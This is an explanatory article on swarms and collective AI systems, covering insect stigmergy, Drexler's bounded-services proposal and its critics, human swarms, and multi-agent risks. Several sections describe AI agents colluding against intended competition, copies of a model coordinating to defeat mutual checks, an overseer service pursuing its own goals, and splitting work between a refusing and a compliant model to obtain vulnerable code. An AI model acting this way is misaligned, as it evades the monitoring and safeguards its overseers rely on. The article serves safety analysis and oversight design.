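# Swarm and collective systems as alternatives to human-like AI, and whether they are safer

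## What swarms and other collective systems are

A swarm is a group of many agents that each act on information from their immediate surroundings, with no agent directing the whole. Ant colonies and bird flocks are the standard natural examples. Engineers have applied the idea to search algorithms, groups of small robots and grids of simulated cells. Since 2025 developers have also run large groups of language-model agents, which are language models that act in steps, use tools and send messages. Swarms are one kind of collective system, which is any system whose capability comes from interacting parts. The parts may be simple or capable, and some may coordinate the rest.

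AI safety research has mostly studied monolithic models, in which one trained model acts as one agent, rather than collective systems. "Human-like AI" is a looser term that usually refers to an artificial mind modeled on a single person, one agent that converses, plans and pursues goals across many subjects. A model can be monolithic without being human-like, such as one that only forecasts the weather. The general-purpose assistants in wide use are both, while a swarm of simple parts is neither. The proposal that collective systems might be a safer route to machine intelligence draws on this contrast, which is much less clear when the parts of the collective are themselves language models.

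### From termites to robots

The idea of the swarm grew out of a puzzle about insects. A termite nest looks planned, yet each termite seems to work with little attention to its neighbours. Theraulaz and Bonabeau's *A Brief History of Stigmergy* describes two rival explanations from the first half of the twentieth century. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler treated the colony as an organism with its own laws, which nobody could yet state. The French biologist Étienne Rabaud held that every insect behaves as if it were alone, and that the common work is a side effect of the insects' attraction to one another.

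In 1959, the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé explained how the termites he studied coordinate through the half-built nest. A worker that meets a certain arrangement of material adds to it, and the new arrangement prompts the next action, by that worker or another. Grassé named this stigmergy, from Greek words for sting and work. *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* (Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella, 1999) quotes his definition: "stimulation of the workers by the very performances they have achieved". The word now refers generally to coordination through marks in a shared environment, including the scent trails of ants.

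Termites begin a nest by dropping pellets of earth more or less at random. According to a 1997 review by Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues, the pellets carry a pheromone, a scent that attracts other workers and then fades. Once enough pellets happen to lie close together, more termites add to the heap, and pillars and arches form. If there are too few builders, the scent fades before the next worker arrives, so pillars appear only when the group is large enough, even though each termite behaves the same way in either case.

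A termite in this account follows a local rule, a rule for acting on what it can sense nearby. It can do this without any picture of the finished structure. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe a 1978 experiment by Smith that shows how little an insect may know of what it is building. The solitary wasp *Paralastor* builds a curved mud funnel over its nest hole in five stages, and the end of each stage is the cue for the next. Smith made a round hole in the neck of a partly built funnel. The hole matched the cue that normally starts the work, so the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first. Although *Paralastor* works alone, a colony that builds by cues depends on them in the same way.

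Self-organisation is the process by which interactions among the parts produce order in the whole, without anything outside imposing it. Garnier, Gautrais and Theraulaz (2007), in *The biological principles of swarm intelligence*, add that the individual's behaviour contains no explicit code for the resulting structure. They give the example of simulated wasps that each sense only the 26 cells around them and add a new cell when they meet certain arrangements. Together the wasps build a nest much like that of a real species in design. This nest-building is emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of the whole that no single part has and that nobody designed a single part to produce.

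Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, moved from explaining groups to making them, by simulating individual birds and letting a flock form rather than scripting each bird's path as an animator could. A summary under the same title from SIGGRAPH, the computer-graphics society at whose conference the paper appeared, gives the rules for each simulated bird, or "boid", in order of precedence. A boid avoids collisions with neighbours and obstacles, then tries to match its neighbours' speed and direction, then tries to stay close to them. To stay close, it moves towards the centre of the nearby boids, since it has no access to the centre of the whole flock.

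The term "swarm intelligence" dates from 1989. According to Martinoli's *Collective Complexity out of Individual Simplicity*, Gerardo Beni, Jing Wang and Suzanne Hackwood introduced the concept while studying simulated robots that organise themselves. Ten years later, a book by Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz extended the term to any algorithm or problem-solving device modelled on insect colonies. This broader definition includes ant colony optimisation, a search method in which simulated ants mark good routes.

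In *Swarm Robotics*, Şahin (2005) records that Beni coined "swarm intelligence" as a "buzz word". Şahin feared that "swarm robotics" would become one too, so he proposed criteria for it. The robots should be autonomous and numerous, with at most a few types and many identical robots of each type. Each robot should be poorly equipped to do the task alone, and should sense and communicate only locally. Şahin accepts modular robots that crawl over one another as a swarm only if they have no central planning or control. These criteria concern robots, but they are also a useful definition of "swarm" in the strict sense.

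### Ants at a fork

One experiment shows self-organisation on a scale small enough to calculate. Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his collaborators connected a nest of Argentine ants to a food source by a bridge with two branches of equal length. These ants lay pheromone as they walk and tend to follow it. At first the ants used both branches, but soon most took the same one. Over repeated trials, each branch ended up with most of the traffic about half the time.

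Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle (2006), in *Ant Colony Optimization*, give a formula that reproduces the result. If A ants have already used the first branch and B ants the second, the chance that the next ant takes the first is:

(20 + A)² / ((20 + A)² + (20 + B)²)

The formula treats the scent on a branch as proportional to the number of ants that have crossed it and ignores evaporation, which is a fair simplification for a trial of about an hour. Researchers chose the 20 and the exponent of 2 because simulations with those values matched the behaviour of real colonies. The 20 acts like 20 imaginary earlier crossings on each branch, so the first few ants have little effect. A single crossing raises the chance that the next ant takes that branch only from 0.50 to 0.52, but squaring magnifies a branch's lead once many ants have crossed.

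Suppose 30 ants have used the first branch and 10 the second. The chance that the next ant takes the first branch is 50² / (50² + 30²), or 2,500 / 3,400, which is about 0.74.

| Ants so far on the first branch | Ants so far on the second | First branch's share so far | Chance that the next ant takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none yet | 0.50 |
| 30 | 10 | 75% | 0.74 |
| 60 | 20 | 75% | 0.80 |
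| 145 | 35 | 81% | 0.90 |
| 480 | 60 | 89% | 0.98 |

At 30 and 10, the leading branch attracts new ants almost exactly in proportion to its existing share, so the lead persists without widening in proportion. At 60 and 20 the split is still three to one, but the chance that the next ant takes the leading branch has risen to 0.80. The next ants therefore tend to raise that branch's share, which raises the chance again. In general, the leading branch draws more than its existing share whenever A times B exceeds 400. This positive feedback turns an accidental lead of a few ants into the choice of the whole colony.

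Garnier and colleagues count positive feedback as one of four ingredients of self-organisation, and the bridge experiment has the other three too. Random variation in the ants' early choices gives one branch a lead, which positive feedback amplifies. This amplification works only if many ants meet the trail. Negative feedback eventually stops the trail's growth, because the colony has a limited number of foragers and the food runs out. The same ingredients can produce more than one stable result, so someone who knew the ants' rule exactly could give the odds for each branch before a trial but could not predict which one the ants would settle on.

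When the branches differ in length, the colony usually settles on the shorter one, although no ant compares the two. Ants that happen to take the short branch get back to the nest sooner, so it has more scent on it when the next ants set out. That scent attracts more ants, which add more scent. But Bonabeau and colleagues report that if experimenters open the short branch only after the long one is in use, the ants do not switch, because the long branch already carries too much scent. According to the formula, after 100 crossings of the long branch and none of the short one, the next ant has a 1 in 37 chance of taking the short branch.

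How easily a colony gets stuck on the long branch depends on what each ant can do. In the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, an ant in the middle of the long branch often detects that it is heading almost at right angles to its goal, and turns back. This use of individual memory is enough for the colony to pick the short branch consistently. Ant-inspired algorithms can also settle on a mediocre solution because of an early accident. To prevent this, Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella recommend letting the artificial scent evaporate and keeping some randomness in each choice.

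Researchers fitted the formula to the behaviour of whole colonies, but for two decades many took it as a description of the single ant. *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)* (Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2012) reports some 600,000 observations of individual ants moving in an empty arena. An ant turned towards the side with more pheromone, by an angle proportional to the difference between the two sides divided by their sum, without the extra magnification that squaring provides. Simulated ants following this rule still formed trails, and adding random error to each ant's heading produced a curve much like the old formula's. The team inferred pheromone levels from earlier traffic rather than measuring them directly, though the result held up under different assumptions about evaporation. The formula therefore describes the colony's choice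 well but is a poor guide to the rule each ant follows. The case is a warning against inferring an individual's rule from the group's behaviour.

### Three kinds of collective system

Artificial collectives differ most in where each part's behaviour comes from. In Reynolds's flock and in ant-inspired algorithms, a person wrote the local rule, usually in a few lines. In a second kind, the designer specifies the result the whole should reach, and a training procedure adjusts the rule until the parts reach it together. The main example is the neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all run the same small trained network on their neighbours' states. Its cells are about as limited as boids, but their learned rule may be hard to put into words.

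In a group of language-model agents, by contrast, each agent is capable by itself. It can read a long document, write a program or plan a project, and it draws on what its model learned in training in each exchange with the others.

| | Hand-written rules | Trained local rules | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Simulated flocks, ant-inspired algorithms | Neural cellular automata | Teams of agents on a software or research task |
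| Capability of each part | Very low; a few fixed responses | Low; one small network | High; useful alone |
| Communication | Sensing of neighbours, or marks in the environment | Numbers passed between adjacent cells | Messages in ordinary language, shared files |
| Coordination by one part | None | None | Often a lead agent, sometimes none |

Many of the language-model groups in the last row are collective systems but not swarms in the strict sense. A lead agent receives the task, divides it, hands out the pieces and assembles the results. The group is collective because its capability comes from work that passes between several agents. It is not strictly a swarm because the lead agent plans for the whole, and the others act on its instructions as well as on what they find around them. Şahin similarly excludes most robot football teams because an outside agent gives each robot its role before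 play begins, so the team is no longer a large group of similar units. He allows broadcasts to all the robots for loading a common program, but not for coordinating them.

Casadei (2023), in *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering*, makes similar distinctions in different terms. He reserves "collective" for groups of largely similar members, including swarms, and uses "organisation" for a group defined by its structure and roles. In his terms, a team under a lead agent would be an organisation.

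Observers can be wrong about whether a group has a leader, so orderly behavior is weak evidence of one. Naturalists long supposed that the queen of an insect colony gathered information and issued orders. As late as the 1980s, two researchers argued that a paper wasp queen set the pace for her workers, but Garnier and colleagues cite work from 2006 that overturned the claim.

Removing the lead agent does not by itself make a team of language models a swarm. If every agent reads the same message board, each has information about the whole group, which violates the condition that agents have only local information. Notes in a shared file count as stigmergy on the broad definition. They don't count on the narrower definition from Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle, which requires communication to be indirect, local and non-symbolic, because written notes are symbolic. High ability does not rule out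 a swarm. Şahin requires only that a single unit be weak relative to the task, and sets no limit on the complexity of its hardware or software. He also offers his criteria as measures of degree and warns against using them as a checklist. A leaderless team of language models working in one code repository would score high on the absence of a director and low on locality.

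## The view that collectives of limited parts are the safer design

The safety case for collective systems depends more on how little each part can do than on whether the system meets the strict definition of a swarm. The case has five premises: each part is too limited to do serious harm alone; people can inspect and test each part before use; no part has a goal for the whole system; the failure of one part does little damage; and people can remain part of the system, making or approving its important decisions.

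Most of this is easy to accept for a simulated flock, because a boid follows three short rules and cannot plan anything. But the argument matters for advanced AI only if a collective can keep these properties while designing drugs or writing software. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued at book length that collectives can do this.

### General ability from bounded services

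In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services" in place of the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that pursues lasting goals and rewrites itself to become more capable. A service is a task performed for a person or a program, such as translating a document or testing another service. Some services coordinate others, so the whole is a collective system but not a swarm in the strict sense.

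No single service needs to do everything. When somebody wants a task done that no existing service covers, development services build one that does. The collection can therefore take on any task, which is what Drexler means by general intelligence.

He describes services as delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A bounded result is a particular output, and the system gets no credit for its later effects on the world. Bounded resources means that training favours systems that use less computing power and information. Bounded time means that the task ends. An agent with almost any long-term goal would benefit from gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, but for a service these would be a waste of effort.

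The bounds apply to the task, not to knowledge. A translation service might draw on a deep understanding of chemistry, history and psychology and still do nothing but translate.

Drexler also argues that rapid progress in AI does not require a self-improving agent. As AI advances, it will gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research, such as designing chips or searching for better network designs. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires a system that is competent at everything. Better tools speed up the development of further tools without any system modifying itself. Moreover, a system able to improve itself would first have to be good at building AI systems. Developers could use that skill to create a self-improving agent, but they could instead use it in an ordinary, open development process.

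The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, describes a version of this model in which human researchers still put the pieces together and full automation of AI research would be nobody's first choice. Drexler, however, expects automation to become nearly complete, so the safety of his model cannot rest on people doing the research.

### One task, from request to release

Suppose a hospital wants to translate its discharge instructions from English into Vietnamese, and no existing service does this well. Going by Drexler's list of development tasks, a consulting service would interpret the request and ask questions, such as whether drug names should stay in English. A design service would propose ways to build the translator from existing components. Development services would then train several candidates and score each on translation quality and computing power used.

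Other services search the candidate translations for sentences that lead to a wrong dose. A model trained to predict human approval flags translations that doctors or patients would object to. The hospital's staff decide which version to use.

The released translator is fixed software that translates each document without carrying anything over to the next. Monitoring services collect errors from many hospitals, and development services use them to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests. At every stage, caring for patients is the hospital's aim, and each service does only its own short task.

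### How limited the parts are

Drexler argues that a service would stay limited, like a race car that cannot carry a load of passengers because its designers built it only for speed. He predicted that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, because unused abilities waste resources. But developers now train one general language model and adapt it to many uses, so the same model can translate, write software and plan a project.

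In his later writing, Drexler no longer requires the parts to be limited. He describes "open agencies", in which some models propose plans, others criticise them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan within a budget and a schedule. He notes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so a highly capable model could fill any of these roles. Safety then has to come from separating the roles. The original premise that no part can do serious harm alone still holds for boids and the cells of a neural cellular automaton, but not for teams of language-model agents.

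Trained parts are also harder to inspect than hand-written ones. Drexler accepts that neural networks are opaque and proposes controls at their boundaries instead. A component cannot pass on information it has never had, and monitors can watch which services a system uses. For example, if a system that organises food production started using services for making neurotoxins, that could trigger a warning. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Drexler adds that people need to understand an AI system's proposals more than the processes that produced them.

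These controls work best on parts that had narrow inputs from the start. A language model has broad knowledge from its training, so restricting its inputs for one task removes little of what it can do. If a part follows a hand-written local rule, an engineer can read the rule and see everything the part can do. Even then, inspecting the part may not show what the group will do. The ants' rule, for example, gives only the odds that an ant takes each branch.

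A collective may also survive the loss of a part, because others can do the same work. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's later synthesis of his views, describes a structure in which no component is critical. This protection is weaker when the parts are copies of one program or model, because a shared flaw can make them all fail together.

### Goals in the links between services

Drexler argues that a group of services need not behave as if it had a single goal when no service has a goal for the whole. Even if each service consistently pursued its own goal, there is no standard way to combine those goals into one for the group, and some would conflict by design, as when one service criticises another's plans. A client could also consult the critic without the planner, which would be impossible if the two were one agent.

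He adds that parts which are fixed functions cannot collude, because they cannot negotiate or adapt to one another's purposes. This is true of the hospital's translator but much less true of language-model agents. Developers can freeze a model's parameters, but an agent running on it still responds to the messages it receives and the notes it keeps, so two agents can bargain. To disrupt collusion among capable parts, Drexler relies on rival roles, varied training and limits on communication. He supports this with the example of human institutions, which carry out large projects without any one person controlling the whole. The comparison makes the design plausible, but it cannot show how well those safeguards would work among highly capable AI systems.

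Drexler concedes that combinations of services could behave like a single powerful agent, even if nobody intended it. He expects harmful interactions among services to be routine, and thinks developers will learn from them which designs to avoid. He thinks this would be easier than confining an agent that modifies itself. The argument works if the problems appear while they are still small enough to correct.

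Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the model with Drexler over several months, describes a more specific danger in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). It comes from an overseer service that selects and combines the others. The hospital might next ask such an overseer to reduce readmissions over the coming year by arranging whatever translations, reminders and appointments it judges useful. The overseer would need to understand the world broadly and carry out plans over a long period. If its training gave it goals of its own, it could use every bounded service to pursue them.

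Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer itself out of bounded services. If so, their real disagreement would be about whether that version could compete. A swarm in the strict sense avoids the problem because it has no overseer, and its parts are usually too simple to hold such a goal. It can still settle on a result that nobody wanted, as the ants did when they stayed on the longer branch.

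### Competition from integrated agents

Ngo sums up his objections as a dilemma: powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also argues that many tasks are hard to divide. To write his reply, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. He also points out that systems trained as one piece, from input to output, were already beating systems that people had divided into parts by hand. Ngo says he broadly agrees with most of a separate summary by Rohin Shah, another safety researcher.

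Drexler answers that combining a set of abilities in one agent does not make them simpler. An agent that could do everything would need the same machinery as the services, in a form that is harder to examine. Drexler later narrowed the claim by accepting single agents for fast, self-contained tasks such as driving or playing board games. He reserves the divided structure for projects that require many skills over a long period, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

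The pseudonymous writer Gwern raises a second objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a response to Holden Karnofsky's earlier proposal that AI systems could give answers and leave people to act on them. Gwern argues that an agent can do whatever such a tool can by choosing not to act, so a well-trained agent should do at least as well. Human approval also limits speed. If a person's check takes half the time needed for each decision, making the program ten times faster raises the overall speed by a factor of only about 1.8, and even an infinitely fast program could at most double it.

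This objection is weaker against Drexler's services than against Karnofsky's tools, because the services can include agents that act, provided their tasks are bounded. Drexler also sees little need for human intervention in basic AI research. He accepts that the need for speed may push people to hand over tactical control in markets and on battlefields. He sees less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because speed matters less there and people can evaluate the advice they receive.

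Ngo doubts that this distinction would last. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's advice, a company has little reason to keep the executive and might then give the system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

Drexler described the practical incentives to build general, self-modifying agents as "surprisingly weak". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are trying to build more agent-like systems because users want them, and that training for effectiveness tends to make systems more driven. Drexler, by contrast, thinks "agentic" products mostly organise work on particular tasks and do not pursue goals of their own. A system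 can act without supervision and still have no goal that outlasts the job. But as customers hand over longer and more open-ended jobs, the bounds on each task restrict the system less.

Despite his objections, Ngo thinks a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent, if both existed. The main dispute is whether people would keep using services once unified agents worked better. Ngo expects unified agents to overtake services eventually and does not trust global coordination to prevent it. According to Alexander, Drexler also assumes that someone will eventually build a dangerous agent, but hopes that by then superintelligent services could help protect the world from it.

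### People as the parts

Louis Rosenberg, who founded the company Unanimous AI in 2014, proposes building a superintelligence out of people. Each part would be highly capable and have its own goals, so the proposal abandons the idea of limited parts and depends almost entirely on keeping people in the system. Rosenberg argues in VentureBeat that the result is more likely to share human values because human judgement goes into every decision. He has a commercial interest in this claim, since his company sells the method.

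In the company's early systems, hundreds of people answered a question together by pulling an on-screen puck towards their preferred answer, while software estimated each person's conviction from their movements. In a later article for VentureBeat, Rosenberg recalls that one such group predicted the first four horses of the 2016 Kentucky Derby in order, at odds of 540 to 1. Although the forecast was impressive, one correct prediction is weak evidence that the method works.

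The newer version uses conversation. Discussion works best in groups of about four to seven, so the software divides a large group into many small ones. An AI agent in each small group summarises its members' views and presents them in a neighbouring group as if it were a participant. Ideas can then spread through the whole group, somewhat as a change of direction spreads through a school of fish.

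Rosenberg reports a test in which 240 people estimated from a photograph how many gumballs were in a jar that held 659. They first answered a survey individually, then discussed the question by text for four minutes in 47 linked groups.

| Method | Error in gumballs | Error as a share of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 361 | 55% |
| ChatGPT, using GPT-4 | 279 | 42% |
| Mean of the 240 survey answers | 163 | 25% |
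| Linked conversations | 82 | 12% |

The linked groups' error was half that of the simple average, but the test used only one jar, and the participants had already thought about the question once. The test did not include small groups talking without the AI links, so it cannot separate the effect of the links from that of discussion. It also measured only accuracy, so it provides no evidence for the safety claim.

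That claim also has gaps. A group of people can agree on something harmful, and its members may not share the values of the people their decision affects. The design also relies on language models to carry ideas between groups, so an error or bias in those models could influence the whole discussion while every decision still appeared to come from people. Finally, the system can decide only as fast as people can discuss. Four minutes of discussion is quick for a public policy question but far too slow for a system that must make thousands of decisions an hour.

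## The view that collectives are harder to keep safe

The opposing view is that dividing ability among many agents moves the danger into their interactions, which safety researchers have studied much less than single models. Its defenders argue that a group can do harm even when every member behaves well, that developers mostly test models one at a time, that nobody may be clearly responsible for what a group does, and that a group could become dangerously capable without anyone noticing. They mainly worry about language-model agents, but the first argument also applies to simple parts, since every ant that stayed on the longer branch was following its rule correctly.

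### Good members, bad results

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' goals and by how people want them to behave. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate but people wanted them to compete, as with firms in a market.

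To demonstrate miscoordination, the team trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to move right for an ambulance, as American drivers do, and another to move left, following Indian practice. When the two shared a simulated road, they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. The researchers built the conflict into the test, so the failure rate doesn't measure how common such conflicts would be. But each driver would have been safe among others with the same training, and testing either one alone would have revealed no problem.

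The example of conflict comes from Piatti and colleagues, who had groups of language models share resources such as the fish in a lake. Even the most advanced of the 15 models avoided exhausting the resource in only 54% of cases. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. For collusion, Hammond and colleagues use the example of German petrol stations, many of which began using software in 2017 that adjusts prices in response to competitors and other data. The software raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. These programs were much simpler than language models, and economists only inferred the collusion from the margins.

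The team expects miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they arise from the agents' incentives, which more capable agents are better at acting on.

AI assistants can cause harm as a group even when each one is loyal to its user. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If thousands of assistants do this, the restaurants fill up with bookings, most of which will be cancelled. Hammond and colleagues consider each assistant aligned because it acts on its user's preferences. Some researchers use "aligned" more broadly, for AI that does good, and they could answer that these assistants were never aligned. The claim that aligned agents can form a harmful group is therefore strongest under the narrower definition.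 It still has some support under the broader one, since two drivers who both want to let an ambulance through can block it.

A group can also have a dangerous ability that no member has. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, a user divided work between a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker one that accepted them. Together the models produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for either alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied simulated companies in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* and concluded that "alignment does not compose by default".

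### The fishing boats

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in Noema, Bariach and Law (2026) describe a hundred fishing boats that leave harbour and then get a radio message to turn back because someone has sighted whales. Ninety captains turn back, some because they don't want to hurt the whales and others because they fear a fine. The other ten carry on and are the only ones to come home with a catch.

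Suppose that 90 of a hundred captains turn their boats back when warned, but after each such day, one in five of those still doing so decides to ignore the next warning. After three days, only 46 would still turn back. The result could be much the same even if the captains never changed their behavior, because those who kept coming home empty would go out of business. Hammond and colleagues list this kind of selection pressure among seven factors that make group failures more likely. It could act quickly on AI agents, since a company can replace a scrupulous agent with a more profitable one in an afternoon.

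Bariach and Law use "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict by aligning the agents individually. The term is looser than the strict sense of "swarm" because it covers agents built by rival companies. They expect such behaviour because aligned agents need not form an aligned collective, and because some agents in any shared environment will have different values, or none. The boats mainly illustrate the second reason, since the trouble starts with ten captains who ignore the warning. The restaurant bookings are a better example of the first.

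The essay compares this situation to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", in which people live in constant conflict because no common power enforces rules. Hobbes proposed establishing an authority over people rather than improving their character. Bariach and Law still consider aligning individual models essential, but they want equally serious investment in the conditions under which agents interact.

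### General ability without a general agent

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, takes the argument furthest. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as a single model in one developer's hands. Under the paper's "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general ability appears first in a network of agents that have complementary skills but individually lack that ability. This resembles Drexler's services model, except that the network may form without anyone planning it. Gharbawi also challenges the single-model assumption in *The gathering swarm*, on a blog by Bank of England staff.

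The paper illustrates the idea with a financial report. Agent A takes the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results into a summary. Together the four agents can produce an analysis that none of them could produce alone. A single capable agent can now do all four jobs, so the example illustrates the mechanism better than it supports the claim that general ability needs a group.

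The economic argument does not depend on that example. A leading general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that sends each task to a suitable one. The paper expects specialists to keep a slight price advantage even if the best models become much cheaper. Ngo, by contrast, expected unified agents to overtake services. A slight saving on each task would favour specialists only if passing work between them cost less than the saving. The paper recognises this, and predicts that the network of agents will stay sparse if they remain expensive to deploy. If common standards made it almost free to connect agents, the network could grow faster than the safeguards.

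General ability might build up gradually as agents acquire skills, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better program for dividing up tasks. It might not need a coordinator, because agents could find one another and trade skills directly. People could be part of the network too. The agents would set the objectives and hire people for narrow jobs, such as those that require a body, whereas in Rosenberg's design people supply the judgement.

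Testing A, B, C and D separately would not reveal what they can do together. In August 2026, Anderson looked for tests of groups in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports only Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, and some basic tests in the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Testing every combination is impractical, because twenty models can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even before anyone varies their tools or instructions. Developers might also have to test their agents against competitors' agents, and Hammond and colleagues point out that commercial secrecy could make this difficult.

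Tomašev and colleagues therefore look for signs in the network itself. The basic sign is that groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across enough different fields to count as general. To detect this, overseers would track the hardest tasks that the best groups can complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They would also watch for "intelligence cores", clusters of agents that stay together and exchange a great deal of information. If general ability arrives gradually, no single threshold will mark it, and overseers would have to judge from the rate of growth. Detecting any of these signs requires seeing most of the traffic between agents, which the operator of a closed marketplace could do but nobody can do on the open internet.

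### Many hands

Suppose the financial report overstates a company's revenue, and a bank relies on it to make a bad loan. Agent B may have fetched an outdated filing, C may have misread a table, and A may have left out a warning from D. Each mistake is small, and four different companies may have supplied the agents. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands".

Hammond and colleagues distinguish two legal difficulties. The first is that liability often depends on someone's failure to take reasonable care, so if neither the developer nor the user could have expected the harm, perhaps nobody is liable, even when only one agent caused it. The second is that when several agents contribute, a court must also divide the blame. The doctrine of joint and several liability, which lets an injured party recover the full amount from any one responsible party, could help with the second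 difficulty, but only after a court has found somebody liable.

People may also lose track of what a group is doing. Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that a person can keep up with perhaps ten agents at most, and that governments should outlaw large swarms. The figure is a rough guess, and it depends on the assumption that a supervisor must follow everything the agents do. Managers of large offices do not try to follow everything their staff do.

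Tomašev and colleagues would rather put the agents in a controlled marketplace with four layers of defence.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Discourage harmful group behaviour through the rules of the marketplace | Barriers between agents and the open internet; fees for actions that burden others; automatic halts |
| Baseline agent safety | Set minimum standards for each agent | Reliable shutdown; resistance to manipulation |
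| Monitoring and oversight | Catch new problems as they develop | Tracking of clusters; human overseers who can intervene; adversarial tests of whole groups |
| Regulation | Give outside authorities power over the marketplace | Liability rules; insurance; limits on concentrated power |

One proposed fee would apply to a database that many agents share. An agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate, so it would pay more to add an entry that is 95% redundant than one with new information. The fee would make considerate behaviour cheaper, whereas the ninety boats faced the opposite incentive.

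Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of the four independently missed one dangerous event in ten, only one in 10,000 would get past them all, but one in ten would if the same flaw defeated every layer. The paper also acknowledges that the marketplace is useful only if agents can affect the outside world, and each channel they use is a possible route for harm. It describes many of the measures as undeveloped, so the plan is more a research programme than a working defence.

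### Lessons from human institutions

One reply to the pessimistic view is that institutions similar to firms, markets and courts, which get useful work out of people with mixed motives, could govern AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues partly agree. They note that company law already assigns liability to a firm as a single legal person, without tracing every decision to an employee. They also suggest that a group of agents could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate exchanges between agents but cannot easily see what happens inside one model. Governing agents this way works best when the group has an identifiable owner, because agents from different suppliers that meet in an open market have no single firm behind them to sue.

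Penalties also depend on identifying who broke the rules. Suppose a day's catch is worth $5,000 and the harbour authority identifies one in four of the captains who ignore a warning. The fine must then exceed $20,000 for ignoring the warning to lose money on average, or $100,000 if the authority identifies only one in twenty. Identification could be harder with AI agents, because an owner can copy an agent, delete it or restart it under another name. Tomašev and colleagues would require each agent to have a permanent identifier tied to its legal owner.

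*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a study in which Idowu and colleagues took tools that people use against collusion, such as fines, audits and leniency for members who report the others, and matched them to measures for AI agents. They found several obstacles, including changeable identities and the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) adds that a group's ability to correct its own errors depends partly on whether members can check one another's identities and claims. Such checks have limits because an agent can have all its facts right and still knowingly do something forbidden.

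### Copies of one model

Another reply is that many groups will consist of copies of a single model, so if developers give that model good values, every member will have them. In a fleet with a hundred copies of one conscientious captain, all the boats would turn back and none would profit by carrying on. Tomašev and colleagues make the related point that copies reduce misalignment within a collective. They mean that the copies' aims fit together, though those aims may still conflict with human values.

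Copies may also have another reason to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues report an argument from decision theory that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the other to choose as it does. If it cooperates, the other probably will too, so cooperating looks better than it would with an agent unlike itself. The same reasoning could help copies collude when people want one to check another's work.

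Copies of the same model also share its faults, so they may all make the same mistake. Anderson argues that when something in a shared environment leads one copy to misbehave, others are likely to follow, even if none of them has a lasting harmful goal. He recommends that developers monitor agents with a different model, ideally one from another model family.

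## The view that the contrast with single minds is overdrawn

Drexler and his critics disagree about which design is safer, but they all treat collectives and single minds as different kinds of things. Some researchers doubt that the difference is so large. They make two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that seemingly single minds, including human ones, are themselves collectives. The second is that groups of language models are not an alien form of intelligence, because the models learned from human writing and coordinate in human language. Much of the evidence for the first claim comes from collectives of simple parts, while the second concerns only groups of capable agents.

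### Minds made of parts

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave the first claim its best-known form in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, quotes his proposal that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents. Each does something so simple that it "needs no mind or thought at all", and intelligence appears when they join in the right kinds of society. Minsky insisted on mindless parts because explaining thought in terms of thinking parts would be circular. A group of language models doesn't meet this condition, since each member is already capable by itself. Ananthaswamy also avoids equating Minsky's theory with groups of AI agents.

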